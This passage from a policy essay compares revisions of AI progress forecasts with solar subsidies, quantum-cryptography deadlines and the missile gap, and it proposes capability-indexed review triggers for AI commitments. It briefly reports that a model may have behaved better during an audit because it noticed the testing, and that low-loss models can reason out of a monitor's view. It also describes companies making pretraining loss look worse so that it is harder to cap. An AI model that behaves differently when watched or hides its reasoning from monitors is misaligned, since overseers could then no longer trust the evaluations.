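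Suppose a lease costs 10 a year for 30 years, and the site earns 20 a year while demand from AI lasts. If the site earns nothing afterwards, AI demand has to last 15 years for the lease to break even, ignoring interest. If other tenants would pay 5 a year afterwards, AI demand has to last 10 years, and if they would pay 8 a year, it has to last only 5 years. The right to sublet and a location that other businesses want can therefore matter more than the forecast of AI progress.

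A company should revise such a lease plan if its sites stand partly empty, if customers don't renew, or if the rental price of computing power moves the same way for several quarters. Signing more leases because METR's doubling time fell would be an over-reaction, and so would cancelling one because a single new model needed less computation to train. Most firms that use AI will never sign a 30-year lease. They rent computing power or pay for it through the price of software, so if their suppliers bet wrong, the prices they pay would change. The contract terms above are their main protection.

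## What happened when estimates for earlier technologies were revised?

In the 2000s, European governments promised fixed payments for solar power for 20 or 25 years, based on an estimate of what solar panels would cost. Panels then became cheaper much faster than expected. A company that signs a 30-year lease on a data centre is making a similar bet. Estimates of the quantum computer needed to break common encryption have also changed quickly, and governments have brought forward their deadlines for replacing that encryption. By contrast, from 1957 to 1961 the United States prepared for a surge in Soviet long-range missiles that never happened.

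### Solar power grew faster than planned

The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy, published a roadmap for solar panels in 2010, when the world had about 40 gigawatts (GW) of them. The world reached its milestones years or decades early:

| Installed capacity | Year in the 2010 roadmap | Year the world reached it |
|---|---|---|
| 200 GW | 2020 | 2015 |
| 900 GW | 2030 | 2021 |
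| 3,000 GW | 2050 | About 2026 |

In 2014, the IEA raised solar's share of the world's electricity in 2050 from 11% to 16% in its high-renewables scenario, according to *How predictable is technological progress?* (2015). That meant about 1,600 GW more solar capacity than in the first roadmap. The world installed nearly that much from 2021 through 2024.

The agency's yearly *World Energy Outlook* repeatedly made a similar mistake. Its main scenario kept annual installations close to their latest level, while the real figure rose from about 17 GW in 2010 to about 600 GW in 2024. The IEA points out that these scenarios show what would happen under existing policies and are not forecasts. That defence is fair because governments kept adding new policies, but many readers used the scenarios as forecasts anyway.

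An error in installations also becomes an error in cost, because solar panels get cheaper as manufacturers make more of them. If c₀ is the cost today and w is the share by which cost falls each time total production doubles, the cost after n doublings is

c = c₀ × (1 − w)^n

Over the long run, the cost of solar panels has fallen by about 20% with each doubling of capacity. Growth from 40 GW to the roadmap's 200 GW by 2020 is 2.3 doublings, which would cut the cost by 40%. The world had about 760 GW by then, or 4.2 doublings, which would cut it by 61%. *Will national renewable costs continue declining?* (2026) finds that its own model still overestimates past solar investment costs in every country shown, even though the model had used the same cost data. It also finds that the scenarios climate researchers rely on show far less uncertainty about future costs than its own forecasts do.

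Simply extending the trend would have led to the opposite error, overestimating solar's growth. *How predictable is technological progress?* reports that the world's use of solar energy grew by 42.5% a year from 1983 to 2013, while total energy use grew by 2.6%. Solar's share of all energy therefore grew by about 39% a year. At that rate, it would rise from 0.22% to 20% in about 14 years, reaching 20% in 2027 in the paper's extrapolation. The paper warned that solar would need new supporting technologies once it became a major source, because it works only when the sun shines. In 2024 solar supplied about 7% of the world's electricity and a much smaller share of all energy.

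The roadmap implied capacity growth of about 17% a year, and the old trend implied more than 40%. Capacity actually grew by about 33% a year from 2010 to 2024. A planner in 2010 would have done better using a range between the two estimates than either estimate alone.

### Three ways to pay for solar power

Germany, Spain and Britain each guaranteed the owners of new solar panels a fixed price for every unit of electricity. Officials set the price a little above the estimated cost, so a small error in the estimate had a large effect on profit. If the price is 40 and the cost is 35, the owner earns 5 per unit. If the cost then falls 30%, to 24.5, the owner earns 15.5, about three times as much, and many more people want to build.

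Spain had a trigger for revising the price it paid for solar power, but the trigger worked too slowly. In 2007 the government offered up to about 44 euro cents per kilowatt-hour and aimed for roughly 400 megawatts (MW) of solar panels. Once installations reached 85% of the target, the rules required the government to keep offering that price for at least another year, however much developers built. Installations passed that mark within months, and by the end of 2008 Spain had about 3,400 MW, more than eight times its target.

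The government then cut the guaranteed price for new plants by about 30% and limited how many could qualify each year, and building almost stopped in 2009. It also cut payments to plants that were already running, first by limiting the hours that counted and then, in 2013 and 2014, by replacing the guaranteed prices. Foreign investors responded with about fifty arbitration claims, and tribunals have awarded them more than €1 billion. Spain won some of the cases and has resisted paying many of the awards. By 2013 its electricity system also had a debt of more than €25 billion, and solar payments were one of several causes.

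From 2009, German law lowered the price paid for power from new solar plants slightly faster if people had installed more than a set amount in the previous year, and slightly slower if they had installed less. The adjustment was only about one percentage point a year, far too small to keep up with the fast fall in panel prices. Germans installed more than 7 GW in each of 2010, 2011 and 2012, several times the planned range, and the government had to pass extra price cuts.

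In 2012 it made the rule much stronger. The price now fell every month, by an amount that depended on recent installations:

| Installations at a yearly rate of | Monthly cut | Cut over a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 to 3.5 GW (the target) | 1.0% | 11% |
| 4.5 to 5.5 GW | 1.8% | 20% |
| More than 7.5 GW | 2.8% | 29% |

If panel costs fell by 30% in a year, the top rate would nearly keep up with them without a new decision by parliament. The rule stopped the boom, but installations fell to about 3.3 GW in 2013 and then to less than 2 GW in 2014, which was under the government's target range.

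Germans also paid a good deal for commitments made before 2012, because plants kept their original price for 20 years. The surcharge on electricity bills that paid for all renewable power rose from about 2 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2010 to 6.2 cents in 2014. But Germany did not change payments to existing plants, so it avoided a wave of claims like Spain's.

Britain at first had no automatic rule for lowering the price paid for solar power. On 31 October 2011, the government proposed halving the price for electricity from household panels, from 43.3 pence to 21 pence per kilowatt-hour, for any system registered from 12 December. This gave the industry six weeks' notice, and the consultation on the cut was due to close on 23 December, eleven days after the registration cutoff. The High Court ruled the plan unlawful on 21 December. In January 2012, the Court of Appeal agreed that the minister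 had no power to apply the cut to systems registered before the new rules existed.

Households that registered before 3 March 2012 therefore kept the higher price for 25 years. For a roof that produces 2,500 kilowatt-hours a year, the difference is worth about £560 a year. Solar companies also sued the government for the business they had lost. Later in 2012 Britain adopted a system much like Germany's, with a price cut every three months that was larger when more solar had been installed.

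The British government was right that panels had become much cheaper and that its budget would run out. It lost in court because of how it made the change. Germany's monthly cuts could add up to an even larger cut over a year, but developers knew the formula in advance, so they could plan for them.

### The shrinking quantum computer

RSA, one of the most widely used encryption methods, relies on the difficulty of finding the two prime factors of a very large number. No ordinary computer can do this in a useful time for a 2,048-bit number. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a quantum computer could do it efficiently. Since then, people planning to replace RSA have needed to know how big that computer would have to be. They usually measure its size in physical qubits, the error-prone hardware units that hold its data.

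Gidney and Ekerå (2019), in *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers in 8 hours*, estimated that a quantum computer would need 20 million qubits to factor a 2048-bit RSA integer. Gidney (2025), in *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers with less than a million noisy qubits*, lowered the estimate to under one million. Both papers assume a square grid of qubits, each connected only to its neighbours, with one error in every thousand operations, so the reduction comes entirely from better methods.

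Because physical qubits make errors, a quantum computer has to combine many of them into one reliable "logical" qubit. The 2019 method needed a little over 6,000 logical qubits. Gidney's new one uses approximate arithmetic to bring this down to about 1,400. Most of them sit idle at any moment, and Gidney packs the idle ones more densely, at 430 physical qubits each instead of 1,352. The total is

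| Part of the machine | Physical qubits |
|---|---|
| 1,280 idle logical qubits, at 430 each | 550,400 |
| 131 active logical qubits, at 1,352 each | 177,112 |
| Workspace | 170,352 |
| Total | 897,864 |

Gidney rounds this up to a million to leave some slack.

The smaller machine takes about five days instead of eight hours, so the 2019 design needs 160 million qubit-hours and the 2025 design about 107 million. The total work fell by only a third, while the number of qubits fell 20-fold. The number of qubits is still the better measure for security, because an attacker who wants to read one valuable message can wait five days but can't use a computer that is too big to build.

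In February 2026, *The Pinnacle Architecture* lowered the estimate further, to 100,000 physical qubits. Gidney had seen no way to cut the number another tenfold without changing the assumptions about hardware, and the new design does change them. *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (2026) explains that the design connects each qubit to ten others, which is hard to build, uses error-correcting codes that researchers haven't yet simulated extensively, and would run for nearly a month. For a related attack on the elliptic-curve encryption used by cryptocurrencies, the paper judges a simpler machine with half a million qubits to be better understood and probably more feasible.

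The drop from 20 million to one million is like a faster trend on an unchanged test, and the drop to 100,000 is like METR's move to a new task suite. The second drop may prove just as important, but a planner shouldn't fit a single trend line to both and use it to predict a date.

### Moving the encryption deadlines

In 2024 the US standards agency NIST published new encryption standards that quantum computers should not be able to break, known as post-quantum cryptography. It also proposed that organisations start phasing out the old methods after 2030 and stop using them after 2035. Gidney supported those dates in 2025, although he did not expect a large enough quantum computer by 2030, writing, "I prefer security to not be contingent on progress being slow."

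The dates look early because of a simple condition, usually credited to the cryptographer Michele Mosca. An organisation is already too late if

x + y > z

Here x is the number of years an institution's data must stay secret, y is the number of years it needs to change its encryption, and z is the number of years until an attacker has a large enough quantum computer. The secrecy period matters because attackers can record encrypted data now and decrypt it later. A hospital that must protect records for ten years and needs five years to switch will be too late if such a machine arrives within 15 years.

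In June 2026 President Trump brought the federal dates forward. The White House's *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (2026) requires agencies to protect their most important systems with post-quantum methods for exchanging keys by the end of 2030 and for digital signatures by the end of 2031. Signatures can wait longer because an attacker can record encrypted messages now and decrypt them years later, but can't forge a signature until a capable quantum computer is available. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, describes the change as moving the federal deadline from 2035 to 2030, which removes about half of the time agencies had left. Google has set its own deadline of 2029.

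In 2024 the US government estimated that moving its civilian systems to quantum-resistant methods would cost about $7.1 billion between 2025 and 2035. An earlier deadline squeezes that spending into fewer years and means replacing some equipment before the end of its life. The National Security Agency (NSA) had reduced this problem for new equipment by announcing well in advance that new purchases for national security systems must use quantum-resistant methods from 1 January 2027.

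On 2 December 2026 the NSA urged the operators of those systems to move faster still. The reason this time was weaknesses in the mathematics of existing encryption methods, rather than a reduction in the size of the quantum computer needed to break them. Anthropic (2026) explained in a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December that researchers at the two companies had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased AI models. The weaknesses affect some of the encryption that protects the internet. The companies reported them to the US government, which referred to them in its announcement. Both companies now plan to finish changing their own systems in the first half of 2027, having previously expected to take several years.

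The NSA and two other US agencies said in a joint statement that the discoveries "do not present an immediate and widespread threat" (Paoletto, 2026, *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*). Eight technology companies backed the call for a faster switch. Richard Horne, head of Britain's NCSC, told organisations with sensitive data or critical systems to speed up but recommended a measured approach for most others.

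A different result made the message harder to follow. Two days earlier, Anthropic had published a new quantum attack on the kind of mathematics behind two of NIST's new standards. If those standards were weak, switching to them faster might make things worse. Otto's article links the NSA's advisory to the attack, but the joint statement of 5 December makes clear that they are unrelated.

In the CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a panel of cryptographers found that the new attack, used against the standards as deployed, needs vastly more computation than the best known attacks, which are themselves far out of reach. The attack does show that larger versions of the standards would add less security than cryptographers had believed. The panel expects the attack to improve but still recommends continuing the switch to the lattice standards, because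 a much smaller quantum computer would break the old methods. It also advises organisations to choose the strongest version they can support, combine methods that rest on different mathematics, and design systems so that they can quickly replace any one method.

NIST (2026) reached a similar conclusion on 3 December. It remains confident in its standards and wants organisations to accelerate their plans aggressively, starting with the most critical systems.

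### The missile gap

The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October 1957, using a rocket that could also carry a nuclear warhead to the United States. American intelligence agencies then had to estimate how many such intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) the Soviets would have. A 1968 paper in the CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1970) gives the successive official estimates, and the *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961) give the views of individual agencies:

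| Estimate made | Soviet ICBMs or launchers by mid-1961 |
|---|---|
| December 1957 | 500 |
| February 1960 | 140 to 200 |
| 1960, Army and Navy view | 50 |
| 1960, CIA view | 150 |
| 1960, Air Force view | 200 |
| September 1961 | 10 to 25 |

The first estimate of Soviet launchers was at least 20 times too high. Even the last estimate was somewhat high, according to the CIA paper. Historians now think the Soviets had no more than about half a dozen launchers ready in 1961.

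The estimators followed Soviet test flights closely and knew the missile's range and probable accuracy. In a draft briefing of February 1961, Sherman Kent, who ran the CIA's estimates office, described this evidence as reasonably firm. The evidence on production and deployment was so thin that Kent would have preferred to give no numbers. But military planners needed numbers, so the estimators assumed that a country with a working missile, and good reasons to want many of them, would build them steadily. They also decided that finding no sign of deployment didn't mean there was none. Soviet leaders encouraged the mistake by boasting about their missiles.

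Under that reasoning, hardly any evidence could lower the estimate. In April 1960 a group of intelligence officers concluded that the Soviets had only one operational ICBM site, the test range at Tyuratam, and briefed the CIA's director. But the official estimate for mid-1961 stayed at 140 to 200. Each agency's figure also suited its interests. The Air Force, which would operate most of America's own missiles, gave the highest number, and the Army and Navy gave the lowest.

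#### What the United States built meanwhile

After Sputnik, the Eisenhower administration sped up several missile programmes, including Polaris, which put missiles on submarines. John F. Kennedy campaigned on the missile gap in 1960. In February 1961, his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, told reporters there was no sign of a gap. The next month, Kennedy asked Congress for ten more Polaris submarines than the 19 already planned, and for twice the capacity to produce Minuteman, a land-based missile.

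By 1967 the United States had 1,054 ICBMs and 41 missile submarines. It would have built many of them even without the fear of a missile gap, because missiles in submarines and underground silos are hard to destroy in a surprise attack and so were useful whatever the Soviets had. But the fear made it easier to ask for more, and the programmes continued after it had proved unfounded.

The Soviets reacted to the real gap, which was in America's favour. Many historians think this inferiority was one reason Nikita Khrushchev sent shorter-range missiles to Cuba in 1962. After that crisis the Soviet Union built ICBMs rapidly and had caught up by about 1970.

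#### How better observation corrected the estimate

The CIA's Corona satellites began returning photographs of the Soviet Union in August 1960. According to Military Wiki, McNamara and Roswell Gilpatric, a deputy who had firmly believed in the missile gap, examined the photographs themselves in January 1961. They found no launchers for the first Soviet ICBM, although these were large and easy to spot.

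Even so, the official estimate did not fall until September. The military history site Weapons and Warfare reports that Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet officer who spied for the West, had described the Soviets' difficulties with their missiles. According to the site, his material had no immediate effect because it clashed strongly with what analysts expected and his reliability was uncertain. The official estimate issued in June remained cautious.

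The State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961) gives the revised estimate of September 1961. By then analysts had identified ICBM sites in the field for the first time, and they knew what to look for because the sites resembled the installations on the test range. They judged that they had good coverage of more than half of the areas where ICBMs were most likely. They attributed the small number to an apparent Soviet decision around 1958 to deploy only a few of the first, cumbersome missiles and wait for a better model.

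The same photographs confirmed the estimate for medium-range missiles, which could reach Europe but not America. The agencies had estimated 250 to 300 launchers in June, and their September estimate was essentially the same. The Soviets had built up their missile forces, but had aimed most of them at Europe. The Air Force still disagreed about the ICBMs, putting the mid-1961 number at about 50, a quarter of its earlier figure.

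### How the three cases compare with AI

| | What people could measure | How the estimate was wrong | Built-in adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar power | Prices and installations, every year | Growth too slow | Strong in Germany from 2012, slow in Spain, none in Britain until 2012 |
| RSA-2048 | The size of machine needed, calculated on stated assumptions | Machine too large | Early deadlines, which governments moved by order |
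| Missile gap | Soviet tests, but hardly any deployment | Far too many missiles | None that linked spending to the estimates |

The IEA had accurate figures on solar power every year and still expected its growth to level off. AI forecasters made the same kind of mistake in 2025, when many of them doubted that the faster trend would last. The missile estimate was worse, but it fell within about a year once satellites could photograph the launch sites. A planner needs to know whether a forecast is wrong because data are missing or because the forecaster keeps assuming that fast growth must stop, since new data fix only the first problem.

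Progress in solar power also fed further progress, since each panel sold made the next one cheaper, much as AI models help to build their successors. This kept solar growing fast, but its doubling time still lengthened, from about two years in the period before 2013 to about two and a half years since 2010, while AI's has shortened. Solar subsidies are also much easier to adjust than safeguards against dangerous AI models. Governments could count panels each month and change a price by 1%, and a mistake cost money. A safeguard can't be reduced to a price, and a mistake may be impossible to undo.

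The qubit estimates most closely resemble the compute thresholds in AI laws, because better algorithms put both out of date. The estimated number of qubits fell 20-fold in six years, or one halving every 17 months, compared with less than eight months for training computation in Anthropic's example of a normal year. Two papers on qubits are too few to establish a trend, though. Estimates for RSA-2048 on the same hardware can only fall, because the older method remains available. The authorities therefore knew the estimates would fall if they changed, and could set early deadlines before they knew by how much.

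They also had something to switch to, because NIST had been preparing replacements since 2016. The only question in 2026 was how fast to adopt them. AI developers have no agreed set of safeguards that they could install sooner, so an early deadline for AI is harder to meet. Outsiders could also check Gidney's numbers, because the paper sets out every assumption and includes its code. In December, however, Anthropic and OpenAI withheld their methods to avoid helping attackers. Organisations now have to spend money based on a warning they can't check, as readers of METR's redacted assessment do.

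The missile gap is a poor reason to dismiss the measured speed-up in AI. The estimators of 1957 projected hundreds of missiles from a few test flights, while the faster AI trend since 2024 appears in the scores of many released models from several companies. The missile gap is more useful as a warning against two other inferences. The first is that firms will use AI models widely and profit from them because the models do well on tests, which is like inferring a deployed force from a successful test flight. McKinsey's flat profit figures suggest that this inference is as unsafe now as it was then. The second is that an ambitious rival must be making secret progress. A company or government that can't see inside a competitor's laboratory may assume the competitor is hiding something and build faster in response.

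Some agreements and plans, including the Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals and London's Thames Estuary flood plan, avoid part of this problem by scheduling new assessments from the start. The United States had no such schedule in 1961, and its missile orders did not fall when its estimate of Soviet missiles did. For AI, the nearest equivalent to the satellite photographs would be independent evaluators with regular access to what companies have built but not released. Unlike the Corona satellites, which photographed the Soviet Union without its permission, these evaluators would need the companies to agree.

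## How should a commitment be written so that it survives a revised trend?

Germany's monthly cuts in solar payments followed a formula, so parliament didn't have to vote each time panels became cheaper. A commitment about AI can also be tied to a formula. The institution has to choose what to measure, link reviews and deadlines to that measure, and agree beforehand who can change the terms. Choosing the measure is the hardest part, because capability can't be counted the way solar panels can.

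### Choose a measure that is hard to fool

In late 2026 the chief scientists of OpenAI and Anthropic disagreed publicly about which measure AI companies should use to pace themselves. OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki, who had proposed common limits for the industry, favoured pretraining loss, which is lower when a model predicts better. Perplexity expresses the same quantity on another scale. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) published the losses of OpenAI's own models, while acknowledging that this shows competitors more clearly where the company stands. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, reports that Pachocki named neither a first limit nor a starting date.

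Loss has advantages for this purpose because one number reflects many abilities and doesn't saturate the way benchmarks do. According to 机器之心, Pachocki also argues that loss can provide warning of abilities that no test has picked up yet, and that a company can measure it before reinforcement learning begins.

Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied on 4 December by publishing Anthropic's losses too, and by arguing that loss alone makes a poor limit because it misses the gains from reinforcement learning. Kaplan showed this with OpenAI's own models, scored on the AECI:

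| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. At the old pace of 15 points a year, that gap is almost ten months of progress. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses although they came out nearly three years apart. This weakness was foreseeable, since Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, warned in January 2025 that laws built around the scale of pretraining would become less effective as companies turned to other methods.

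Companies could also manipulate loss. Kaplan lists several ways to make a model's loss look worse without hurting the finished product, such as changing how the learning rate falls at the end of training or training partly on a different objective. Customers never see the loss, so a company gives up almost nothing by making it worse. Making a model look weaker on a broad capability index is harder, because the company would have to sell a worse product or lie. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give a cruder example. A model that never outputs the letter Z has infinite perplexity but could still be extremely capable. They think auditors would catch this but might struggle to say whether an unusual training objective counts as cheating.

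A cap on pretraining could also push companies towards heavier reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers riskier. Anthropic runs thousands of reinforcement-learning environments, and a flaw in the rewards of just one can teach a model bad habits. As evidence that better pretraining may be safer, Kaplan gives misalignment scores, where lower is better, from automated audits of four Claude models that went through the same later training. The scores fall from 3.19 for the smallest, Haiku 5.5, to 2.67 for the largest, Fable 5.2. This evidence is weak because there are only four models, and Fable 5.2 also showed the most awareness of being tested, which may have improved its behaviour during the audit. Kaplan concedes that better pretraining also carries a risk, because models with lower loss can do more of their reasoning without writing it down for a monitor to read.

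A limit on loss would also be vulnerable to a revised trend. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two lines to OpenAI's figures and found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards. If companies had agreed on a limit 0.03 below the best existing model's loss, they would have reached it in 16 months at the old rate and in ten weeks at the new one. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the bend in OpenAI's graph comes from the way the company measured loss. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that OpenAI tested on only a small amount of text.

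Losses aren't comparable across companies either. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports Kaplan's caution that each company measures loss on its own data and in its own units, so only the shapes of the curves can be compared. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fairly easily build a shared test set.

Loss is still useful in a commitment if it is used only to tighten the terms. A low loss suggests that a model is at least fairly capable, so a fall in loss can bring a review forward. But a company shouldn't skip a review because of a high loss, which doesn't show that a model is weak. Kaplan notes that loss can be used to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, which would let evaluators prepare before the model is finished. A capability index measured after all training is a better basis than loss for counting progress. In *The Case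 Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) thinks that AI's share of development work and the quality of monitoring deserve at least as much attention as model performance.

### Let progress set the date of the next review

With a capability index in place, a commitment can require a review every 4 index points or every 90 days, whichever comes first. If the index rises by v points a year, the interval in days is the smaller of 90 and

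365 × 4 / v

| Pace (points a year) | Days to gain 4 points | Next review due after | Points gained between reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 183 | 90 days | 2.0 |
| 15 | 97 | 90 days | 3.7 |
| 24 | 61 | 61 days | 4 |
| 29 | 50 | 50 days | 4 |
| 58 | 25 | 25 days | 4 |

At 15 points a year, the pace of Anthropic's models before October 2025, the 90-day limit triggers each review, and the company holds four a year. Above about 16 points a year, the models reach the points limit first. At 29 points a year, their pace since then, a review falls due after 50 days, or about seven times a year. With a 90-day rule alone, the models would gain more than seven points between reviews. The extra reviews happen without anyone having to agree that progress has sped up, and they stop automatically if it slows down.

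The company has to count its internal models, as Anthropic's scores for 2026 show. The strongest model it had released by June scored 169.9 on the AECI. Unreleased models reached 175.8 in August, 181.8 in September and 186.3 in November, so a clause that counted them would have required three reviews in five months. A clause that counted only released models would have required two. The second review would have examined Fable 5.2, which scored 179.4, almost seven points below the model Anthropic's staff were using by November. Now that Anthropic has paused general releases of new frontier models, further progress might not trigger a clause based on released models at all.

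Those models also improved in steps of 4.5 to 6 points, so a company may not learn that it has passed the 4-point mark until a new model is finished. The commitment should therefore require the company to score each new model before staff start using it for research. Forecasting the score from the model's pretraining loss would give the reviewers some notice.

Index scores are noisy, too. Epoch AI gives Gemini 3 Pro a score of 154, with an interval from 151.5 to 158.4, which is wider than the 4-point step. If each score is typically off by 2 points and the errors are independent, the difference between two scores is typically off by 2.8. A company whose models hadn't improved would then appear to gain at least 4 points about 8% of the time, and one whose models had gained 8 points would fail to trigger a review equally often. Neither mistake is serious, because a false alarm leads only to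 one early review, and the 90-day limit still applies after a miss.

A shorter interval between reviews doesn't help if each review takes too long. Anthropic found that its original three-month interval made evaluations rushed, so it doubled the interval. If a clause requires a review every 4 points, a 60-day review can't keep up once the pace passes 24 points a year, whereas a 14-day check could keep up to about 100. So the clause should require a short, standard check at each step, covering the score, the recent pace and the status of planned safeguards. A full review can follow when the check finds an important change. If the company can't finish a check on time, it should hold back its newest model until it has, because otherwise the easiest response to faster progress is to let the reviews fall behind.

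### Start early enough to finish

A review is only useful if there is still time to act on what it finds. If a safeguard takes a year to build, the trigger for building it has to lie a year before the point of danger, and the distance covered in that year depends on the pace. With X as the index level at which the safeguard must be ready, v as the pace and L as the lead time in years, the trigger is

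X − v × L

For a time horizon, the danger level H and the doubling time D give a trigger at

H / 2^(L / D)

The Environment Agency's *Thames Estuary 2100* plan, adopted in 2012, applies the same principle to London's flood defences. Because nobody knew how fast the sea would rise, the planners listed several options, from raising the river walls to building a new barrier, instead of committing to one design and a fixed building date. They estimated the water level at which London would need each option and when the water would reach that level, then subtracted the time needed for planning and building to get a date for the decision. The agency tracks ten indicators, including sea level, the condition of the walls and how often the Thames Barrier closes, and updates the plan as they change. In 2023 it moved the date for raising the defences in inner London from 2065 to 2050.

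When a trend speeds up, the time left to decide shrinks by a larger share than the time until the deadline. Suppose London needs a new barrier once the sea has risen another 50 centimetres, and building it takes 25 years. If the sea rises 5 millimetres a year, the city has 100 years and can wait 75 before deciding. If it rises 10 millimetres a year, the city has 50 years and can wait only 25, so doubling the pace cuts the time left to decide by two-thirds.

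Applied to AI, the formula gives the horizon at which an institution has to start work, if a safeguard must be ready when the best models reach a horizon of one working month (167 hours):

| Lead time | Doubling every 7 months | Every 131 days | Every 89 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 124 hours | 103 hours | 82 hours |
| 6 months | 92 hours | 64 hours | 40 hours |
| 18 months | 28 hours | 9 hours | 2.3 hours |

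The best models reached a horizon of about 40 hours in the autumn of 2026. An institution that needs 18 months to prepare is already late at any of these speeds. One that needs six months has to start now if horizons double every 89 days, and can wait a little if they double more slowly. Shortening the lead time helps more than improving the forecast. If the institution does 12 of the 18 months' work in advance, its trigger for starting the rest rises from a horizon of 9 hours to one of 64, assuming horizons double every 131 days.

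An institution should recalculate the trigger whenever a review finds a new pace, and sometimes the new trigger will already have been passed. Suppose a company needs a safeguard ready at 200 points on the AECI and needs six months to build it. At 15 points a year, the trigger is 192.5. At 29 points a year, it is 185.5, just below the 186.3 that Anthropic's strongest internal model had reached by November. A company in that position should start at once, but it would have about 172 days left for 182 days of work, so the clause also has to stop it from using a model above 200 points before the safeguard is ready.

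Two scores from consecutive reviews are a poor guide to the pace. With a typical error of 2.8 points in the difference, the estimated pace would be off by about 20 points a year if the scores were 50 days apart, by 6 if six months apart and by 3 if a year apart. A longer window is more accurate but slower to show a change. Six months after a jump from 15 to 29 points a year, a 12-month average would still be only 22. The clause can use the higher of the six-month and 12-month paces. This will sometimes start the work too early, which is the less serious mistake if the first months are spent on planning and testing.

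A fixed safety margin isn't enough, because it gives less warning as progress speeds up. Anthropic's first scaling policy, from 2023, called for a sixfold margin in effective compute. If effective compute grows 9-fold a year, that margin gives almost ten months of warning. If it grows 81-fold, which is Anthropic's own example of a doubled pace, the margin gives less than five. Anthropic also reported, a year after the policy, that its evaluations in one area had not been designed to establish the margin, and that its techniques couldn't predict it with confidence.

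### A faster route for tighter limits

The 1987 Montreal Protocol, the treaty that phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, has two ways of changing its rules. Adding a new chemical takes an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. Cutting production of a chemical already on the list takes an adjustment. The parties try to agree on adjustments by consensus. If they can't, a two-thirds majority is enough, provided it includes majorities of both the developing and the developed countries voting. The adjustment binds every party about six months after formal notice, without new ratification.

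The parties used both routes at a meeting in London in June 1990:

| Change agreed in London | In force | Time taken | Doublings in that time, at 131 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjustment: faster cuts in chemicals already covered | March 1991 | 8 months | 1.9 |
| Amendment: new chemicals | August 1992 | 25 months | 5.9 |

The original Montreal Protocol required countries to halve their use of CFCs, the main ozone-depleting chemicals, by the end of the 1990s. The London adjustment changed this to a complete phase-out by 2000, and a further adjustment in 1992 moved the date for developed countries to 1996. The parties also committed to a scientific assessment at least every four years, so they received new evidence on a schedule.

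An AI agreement could divide its terms in the same way. Changes to numbers such as index levels, review intervals and deadlines would go through the quick route, and new kinds of duty or company would go through the slow one. The European Commission's power to change the AI Act's compute threshold resembles an adjustment, but no scheduled assessment requires the Commission to consider using it. The signatories have to accept the quick route at the start, and they will do so more readily if it covers only a few numbers.

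The Montreal Protocol had advantages that AI agreements lack. A small number of companies made most of the chemicals it controlled, substitutes became available, and the treaty restricted trade with countries that stayed out. Even its quick route for tightening limits took eight months in 1990, too slow for a clause that is reviewed every 50 days. A single company can move faster if it authorizes one person or body to tighten a limit the same day.

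### Who decides, and what if the measure breaks?

Larsen and colleagues point out that Pachocki's proposal doesn't say who would judge whether a company has respected a limit, but they support it provided that a reasonable third party does the judging. The proposal's auditors would read the training code and data and try to draw out abilities that a company had hidden. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) also says that third parties would ideally decide which developers have to argue for the safety of their systems and whether the arguments are good enough. The most practical candidates are independent evaluators who work inside a company with access like an employee's, which both Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to allow, according to 机器之心. The evaluator should calculate the pace and the trigger, because the company has a reason to find the pace low and the trigger far away.

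Benchmarks can also be flawed. About four in ten problems in the first version of FrontierMath turned out to have errors. Epoch AI rescales the old scores to adjust for this, and uses only the corrected version for models that have taken both. A commitment should likewise say that when the index changes, the evaluator will rescore the last model it reviewed on the new version and count the 4 points from there. Otherwise, a re-estimate alone could trigger or cancel a review.

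An AI commitment should name a fallback from the start, in case its index saturates, disappears or proves to have been manipulated. Trillions of dollars of loans and other contracts once had interest rates tied to LIBOR, a benchmark based on banks' own estimates of their borrowing costs. After banks were found to have manipulated the rate, regulators arranged to retire it. Many older contracts had no workable replacement, and in 2022 the US Congress passed a law to supply one. For an AI commitment, the fallback can simply be to hold reviews twice as often until the evaluator has approved a successor index. That gives the company a reason to maintain the index and to repair it quickly if it fails.

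A limit should be easier and faster to tighten than to loosen, because the harm from a limit that is too loose may be permanent, while a company whose limit is too tight loses some time and can recover most of it. An evaluator could therefore tighten a limit alone and with immediate effect, but loosening it would require a second body's consent, published reasons and a waiting period.

Larsen and colleagues give another reason to loosen a cap slowly. If the cap stops companies from training stronger models but not from improving their algorithms, they accumulate improvements they haven't used. When the cap ends, or when a company breaks it, capabilities can jump almost to where they would have been without it. Unused methods can also leak to others in the meantime. Raising the limit in small steps, with a review after each one, would spread out the jump.

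The asymmetry can go too far, though. If every false alarm permanently tightens the rules, companies will stop reporting alarms or refuse to sign at all. An emergency tightening should therefore expire after a few months unless the second body confirms it.

### Flexibility against credibility

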